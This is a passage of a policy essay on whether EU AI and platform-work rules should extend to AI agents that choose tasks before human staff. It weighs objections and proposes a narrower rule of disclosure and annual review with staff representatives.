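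The main argument for extending the rules is that letting agents choose their tasks can produce the same division of work as using AI to assign them. A company could stop using AI to assign tasks by performance and instead let agents take what they want first, leaving people the rest. It might then avoid the legal duties for high-risk AI systems, even though its staff had no more say than before. Staff would also know less about the process than a courier who can ask a platform how its system works.

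One objection is that taking a task is different from managing a person. A colleague who volunteers for every interesting repair also leaves the dull ones to others, and nobody expects a legal explanation. The comparison is weaker for an agent that can take a hundred repairs overnight, but it does show why a right to an explanation for every task would be excessive. With 1,000 tasks a week, explaining one award in 50 would take five hours a week at 15 minutes each.

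Treating all such agents as high-risk would also go too far. Almost any coding agent can take tasks from a shared list, and its maker can't know which teams will let it choose first. Measuring the effect on each employee would require monitoring them more closely, which these laws try to limit. There is little evidence of harm, because the experiments on task allocation were so short.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Employers could tell staff which types of work agents may take first, and review with staff representatives each year how the division of work has changed. The figures for the review could cover types of work instead of individuals. This would extend the directive's duties to inform and evaluate without requiring an explanation for each task, and the annual review would give people a regular chance to notice gradual changes. However, the rule would do little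 to help a programmer whose employer reads the figures and changes nothing.

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III of the AI Act if they meet the Act's conditions. By 2 December 2029, it must also review the Platform Work Directive and propose any amendments it considers appropriate.
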